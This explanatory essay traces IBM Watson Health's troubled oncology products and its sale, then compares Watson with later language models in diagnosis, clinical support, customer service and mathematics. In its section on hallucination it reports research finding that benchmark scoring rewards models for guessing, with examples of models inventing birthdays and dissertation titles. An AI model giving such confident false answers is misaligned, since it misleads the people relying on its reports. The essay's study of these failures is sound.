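STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018) reported on internal slides that a senior Watson Health doctor had presented a year earlier. The slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" by Watson for Oncology. In one, a lung-cancer patient was already bleeding severely, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. According to the slides, the main cause was the training, which had used a small number of "synthetic" cases, meaning patients whom doctors had made up.

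In a statement quoted by Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering responded that it believed the errors occurred while IBM was testing the system and that no real patient had received the advice. This is an important correction because testing is meant to find errors. But it doesn't resolve the complaint about the training, or that of the doctor who told IBM, according to Healthcare Dive, "We can't use it for most cases". IBM said it had improved the product with 11 software releases in a year, and that Watson for Oncology had supported the care of 84,000 patients at 230 hospitals.

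Two weeks later, The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen of IBM's partners and clients had stopped or cut back oncology projects that used Watson. John Kelly, an IBM senior vice president, replied in a post called "Setting the Record Straight". Healthcare Innovation's *IBM pushes back on negative Watson Health stories* (2018) quotes his complaint that such articles "distort and ignore facts" when they suggest that IBM had not made enough progress. Kelly could fairly object if readers concluded that Watson was useless, but IBM still had no trial showing that Watson for Oncology improved patients' health. The number of hospitals using the product was only evidence of sales.

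### The sale to Francisco Partners

On 21 January 2022 IBM agreed to sell Watson Health's data and analytics business to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. The sale included MarketScan, a database of insurance claims, and Micromedex, a drug reference service, both of which IBM had acquired with Truven. It also included the imaging software from Merge and products for running clinical trials and social programs. IBM kept the Watson name and its general AI technology. It had already stopped selling Watson for Oncology.

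The companies did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg reported that it was more than $1 billion. IBM had paid $3.6 billion for Truven and Merge alone. The deal closed in mid-2022, and the new owner, Francisco Partners, named the business Merative. Francisco Partners had bought mostly data and software that IBM had acquired from others a few years before.

### Why Watson Health failed

Many people blamed medical records. Lynda Chin, who led the MD Anderson project, said that teaching a machine to read them was "a lot harder than anyone thought", because they were full of abbreviations, mistakes and personal writing styles. MD Anderson then replaced its records system in 2016, and nobody adapted the Oncology Expert Advisor to the new one. These problems must have caused much of the delay in the MD Anderson project. They explain less about Watson for Oncology, because a nurse could type in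 the details. The oncologists in Florida had given Watson the facts of the case and still learned nothing from its answer.

Chin considered a shortage of data the more serious obstacle. She said that even 10,000 lung-cancer patients were too few to show which small groups responded well to a treatment. She had given the university's auditors other reasons, including a lack of interest from outside hospitals and slow security reviews. Dinsmore argues in *More Trainwreck Thoughts* that the team knew from the start that it had only one hospital's data, and that the real cause was poor management. He is probably right that someone should have asked other hospitals whether they wanted the system before spending $62 million on it, but better management would not have produced the missing data.

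The design seems to me to explain more than the records do.

DeepQA was good at finding an answer that somebody had already written down. A treatment decision often has no such answer, and Siegel warned in 2011 that medicine would differ from the quiz in roughly this way. After IBM replaced the search for answers with the opinions of one hospital's doctors, the product's recommendations reflected that hospital's habits. Oncologists in Denmark agreed with the recommendations in only about 33 percent of cases, complained that the product relied too heavily on American studies, and decided not to buy it.

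IBM also sold Watson well before it had the research to support it. Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, defended selling Watson without a clinical trial by pointing out that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison fails because a parachute's benefit is enormous and obvious. Watson mostly recommended what doctors would have done anyway, so any benefit was likely to be small, and detecting a small benefit takes a careful trial. Still, overselling mainly explains why the disappointment was so public, since more modest advertising would not have changed the product hospitals received.

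The business case was weak even if the advice was sound. Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought. At those prices, all 84,000 patients IBM counted in 2018 would have brought in between $17 million and $84 million before consulting fees, far less than the cost of a unit with thousands of employees. The hospitals that could most easily pay had their own specialists, and those that most needed the advice were often in poorer countries. Watson's design and the weak business case therefore best explain its problems in medicine, though bad records and poor management made matters worse in Houston.

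### Customer service, law and the Watson name

Outside medicine, Watson found the kind of work Baker had expected. By 2013 it was answering call-center questions, as Forbes' *IBM's Watson Now Tackles Clinical Trials At MD Anderson Cancer Center* mentions in passing. IBM later sold companies a tool called Watson Assistant for building their own chatbots. A bank, for example, would list customer requests, such as replacing a lost card, and give several ways of phrasing each one. The software learned to match a new message to a request on the list, and the chatbot then followed a script the bank had written.

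This was useful, but it had little in common with the machine that played *Jeopardy!*. Watson Assistant chose from a fixed list of requests, and DeepQA had no such list. Watson Discovery was closer to the original because it searched a company's documents for relevant passages.

In law, the best-known attempt came from a startup, ROSS Intelligence, which used Watson to build a research tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from cases. The law firm BakerHostetler adopted it in 2016 for bankruptcy work. The publisher Thomson Reuters later sued ROSS for copying material from its Westlaw service, and the cost of the lawsuit forced the company to close in 2021. Its closure is therefore not good evidence about whether the technology worked.

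Watson also replaced some workers. Around the start of 2017, the Japanese life insurer Fukoku Mutual announced that a system based on Watson would replace 34 employees who processed claims. But sales were never large enough to transform IBM. In a 2017 investigation, STAT reported that IBM's revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, and that revenue had also slipped in the division built around Watson. STAT cited the financial firm Jefferies, which had reported that the consulting needed to set up Watson was putting customers off.

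IBM brought back the Watson name in May 2023 with watsonx, a set of products that businesses use to build and manage their own AI systems. Watsonx is still IBM's AI brand in 2026. The products run on large language models, some made by IBM and others by outside companies, and they produce answers differently from the 2011 Watson.

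## Did later language models do what Watson was expected to do?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. What it has learned is spread across billions of numbers called weights. During pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, and developers adjust the weights slightly each time to make the actual next piece more likely. In a later stage, called post-training, they reward the model for following instructions and giving good answers.

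### From question to answer

When someone types a question, the software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software adds one of them, usually a likely one, to the answer and repeats the calculation with that token included. This basic process does not look anything up or check the result.

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps because the model then generates its answer from text that includes those steps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, perhaps partly because it receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in steps, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

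A model can also use retrieval, in which software searches the web or a company's files and adds relevant passages to the question. This restores something like Watson's search and gives the model facts newer than its training data.

### The airports clue again

In the category "U.S. Cities", Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue asking for a city with airports named for a World War II hero and a World War II battle. A language model processes the category and the clue together, so "U.S. Cities" can influence every token of the answer. Its training text often mentions Chicago, O'Hare and Midway together, which should make "Chicago" a likely answer from the start. A model that reasons in steps might first write that Midway was a battle in 1942, that Chicago has a Midway Airport, and that O'Hare was a Navy pilot. With retrieval, it could check these facts on a page about Chicago's airports.

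However, a correct answer would prove little, because people have been writing about this clue since 2011 and the answer is almost certainly in the training text.

| | DeepQA in 2011 | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge sits | In stored documents and a few databases | In the weights, plus any documents that retrieval adds |
| How candidates arise | Searches collect several hundred, and scoring programs compare them | The model builds one answer token by token, sometimes after weighing alternatives in its reasoning steps |
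| How confidence is expressed | A score for each candidate, based on results from old clues | A probability for each token, and whatever the wording of the answer conveys |
| How errors look | Sometimes absurd, like a Canadian city under "U.S. Cities" | Usually fluent and plausible, like a wrong date in the right format |

Baker expected a diagnostic assistant to show doctors a confidence level beside each illness. A language model's probability for a token depends on phrasing as well as facts, so it is not the probability that the answer is true. A user can ask the model for a percentage, but the model generates that as text too. Someone would have to check such percentages against real outcomes, as with Watson's 73 percent for Lyme disease.

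### Why wrong answers sound confident

Adam Kalai and his coauthors asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Three popular models each invented a title for his dissertation. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Watson was less prone to this mistake because it took its candidate answers from documents, so it would more likely have given the title of a real work by someone else.

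Pretraining is part of the explanation. A model that produced only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, so producing them must be at least as hard as sorting them. Kalai and colleagues prove that, apart from correction terms that are often small, a pretrained model's rate of false statements is at least twice its error rate on the sorting task. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it cannot work out one that was missing from its training text.

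The share of facts that appear only once in the training text gives a rough estimate of how many are missing altogether. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, the proof implies that a pretrained model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A finished product need not hallucinate, however. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate, but it would be much less useful.

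Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance more often, but the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know" and deduct no points for a wrong answer. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For a threshold of 90 percent, the penalty is nine points.

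An ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue already works roughly like this. A wrong response loses as much money as a correct one earns, so a contestant, ignoring the opponents, should answer only when more than 50 percent confident. In Final Jeopardy, a contestant who gives no response loses the wager just as if the response were wrong, and so should always guess. Watson gave its Toronto answer under this incentive, which most language-model benchmarks also create. Because the game usually penalized bad guesses, Watson's engineers had a strong reason to make its confidence scores accurate.

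Language models contain useful information about their own uncertainty. After pretraining, the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 gave to answers on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were right, but further training made the match worse.

### Difficult diagnoses in a simulation

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is the closest modern counterpart to the medical Watson that IBM demonstrated in May 2011. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) describes it as several AI agents working together like a panel of doctors. The system starts with limited information about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. It therefore attempts both steps Wachter described in 2010, listing possible illnesses and choosing tests to decide between them.

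Microsoft published results for its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in the journal *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent. A version designed to save money on tests scored 81 percent on the hard cases.

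This is much better evidence of diagnostic skill than IBM's single invented patient. The emergency result is arguably more impressive, because the physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally send the hardest cases to specialists. But the simulation also denied the doctors some of their usual advantages, since they could not see or examine anyone.

Every case also came with an expected diagnosis, so the test resembled a quiz in the way that had worried Siegel. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' assessments.

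### When the public asks

Real patients could change the results a lot. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use at home, which was mostly an internet search.

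When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases. The group without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of doing so compared with people using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in deciding what to do next.

The conversations failed at more than one point. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, but only 34 percent of these were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

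Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. The simulated patents got better results than the real people, and their scores only weakly predicted how people did. This is a good reason to wait for the Boston study before assuming that MAI-DxO's 83 percent will carry over. The three chatbots were older models. Newer ones may ask better questions, but higher medical exam scores would not show this.

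### A second opinion in Nairobi

Baker had expected doctors, not the public, to judge the machine's suggestions. AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, is closer to that arrangement. It runs on GPT-4o and reviews a clinician's notes during the visit. A green signal means no concern, yellow offers optional advice, and red opens a warning. The clinician must acknowledge the warning but still makes every decision.

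The design avoids much of the extra work that hurt earlier diagnostic programs. AI Consult reads notes that clinicians already type into the electronic record and responds in under three seconds on average. Penda's first version required clinicians to press a button, and they used it in only about 60 percent of visits.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to AI Consult. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

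The improvement did not come from the software alone. In the first month, clinicians who could see serious warnings left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who could not. The tool had its larger effect only after Penda brought in coaching, enthusiastic colleagues at each clinic, and reports on how often each clinician left a warning unresolved.

Patients did not clearly benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of those treated with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians who rated the visits saw only the records, so some of the apparent improvement in care may have reflected better note-taking. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

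*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu et al., 2026) reports a later, larger test of patients' health. Researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. According to ReachMD, treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with AI and 2.0 percent without it, which is not a significant difference, although documentation and treatment plans improved. Because failures were rare, the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients.

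The Penda trial comes closest to testing Baker's diagnostic assistant. MAI-DxO handled the kind of puzzling cases he had in mind, but it worked without a doctor, and his claim was about what doctors would do with a machine's suggestions. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit that matches his example well. A clinician named Njeri heard a whoosh in a baby's chest that she says she would have missed without AI Consult, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

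One case cannot show how often this happens, but the lower error rates make it likely that such catches are fairly common. IBM never produced comparable evidence for Watson for Oncology.

### Customer support

Language models have also done the work Baker expected Watson to do first. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant followed each text chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average.

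The least experienced and least skilled agents gained the most. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little. A likely reason is that the assistant had learned from the chats of successful agents and passed on their habits. IBM had wanted to spread the expertise of leading cancer doctors in much the same way, but a support company can see within minutes whether the advice solved the customer's problem, much sooner than a cancer doctor can see whether a treatment worked.

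A 15 percent productivity gain would let a company serve the same number of customers with about 13 percent fewer agents, though it might not actually cut jobs. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to examine the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service. They found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers had held up better.

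This result fits Baker's forecast that machines would displace people who answer questions, but it is weaker evidence than the productivity study because it covers many occupations besides call centers and did not come from an experiment. It also can't show whether the young people employers did not hire found something better, which Baker's optimism depended on.

### Baker's four limits

Baker told Roell that Watson could not converse, have original ideas, create theories or understand causes, and that people could remain ahead in all of these for decades.

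Conversation was the first of Watson's limits that later language models overcame. Ordinary people now hold long exchanges with chatbots on almost any subject. The British medical study shows that a fluent conversation can still fail to draw out what matters. Good doctors learn to draw it out over years of practice, and doing so is harder than holding a conversation, the standard Watson failed.

The best evidence on whether later language models can produce original ideas comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every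 step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Alpöge guided the approach, so the ideas were not all Claude's, but he says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians had failed to find a proof for more than 160 years, so the training text could not have contained one. Baker's forecast that people could stay ahead for many decades therefore already looks doubtful in mathematics. However, mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can reject bad ideas automatically, and there is no such test for new ideas in history or business.

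It is harder to judge whether a model could create a theory. Riemann had already stated what needed proving, but someone creating a theory must also decide what needs explaining and which concepts to use. The proof is strong evidence that a model can do difficult work within an existing theory, but only indirect evidence that one could invent a theory like natural selection.

A diagnosis is a claim about what is causing the symptoms, and MAI-DxO diagnosed more accurately than the physicians did. It also chose tests to distinguish between possible explanations. It may have done some of this by matching cases to patterns in medical writing, and its score doesn't measure how much. A stricter test would be to have a model predict the effect of a treatment in a situation that nobody has written about. Still, a system that identifies causes this well has passed the limit in practice, however it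 works internally.

### Whether the models understand

The most serious evidence that language models lack understanding is that small changes in wording can completely change their answers. In the British study, two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor who understood the danger would not give such different advice because of a slight difference in phrasing.

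Defenders of the models can reply that people also misread questions. Baker asked Roell how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark. She said two, although the ark was Noah's, and Baker pointed out that Watson fell for such tricks too. Nobody would conclude that Roell did not understand the story. A few bad answers therefore cannot settle whether a model understands, and the letter-counting example suggests that some failures disappear when a model works through a problem in steps. This is not very reassuring for medical use, because a patient needs advice that is right however the question is phrased.

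Ferrucci, who had led the Watson project, held machines to a different standard. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Ferrucci*, he said they should be able to explain an answer so that others can follow and judge the reasoning. He thought a machine that could only predict the right answer might be extremely useful, but he compared it to an "alien intelligence". Language models produce explanations, whereas Watson could only display its evidence. However, a persuasive explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. Fridman objected that human explanations are often just convincing stories too, and Ferrucci largely agreed.

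Ferrucci added that even a mathematical proof has to convince other mathematicians. The Riemann proof shows that a proof can now be correct and still be very hard for people to follow. The first version was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line a second without sleeping. A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November and would take about 21 hours at the same pace. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein (2026), reports computer checks that confirmed both versions. Baker's comparison of Watson to a parrot no longer fits a system that can help find such a proof, but people may need much longer to understand the proof than the computer needed to check it.
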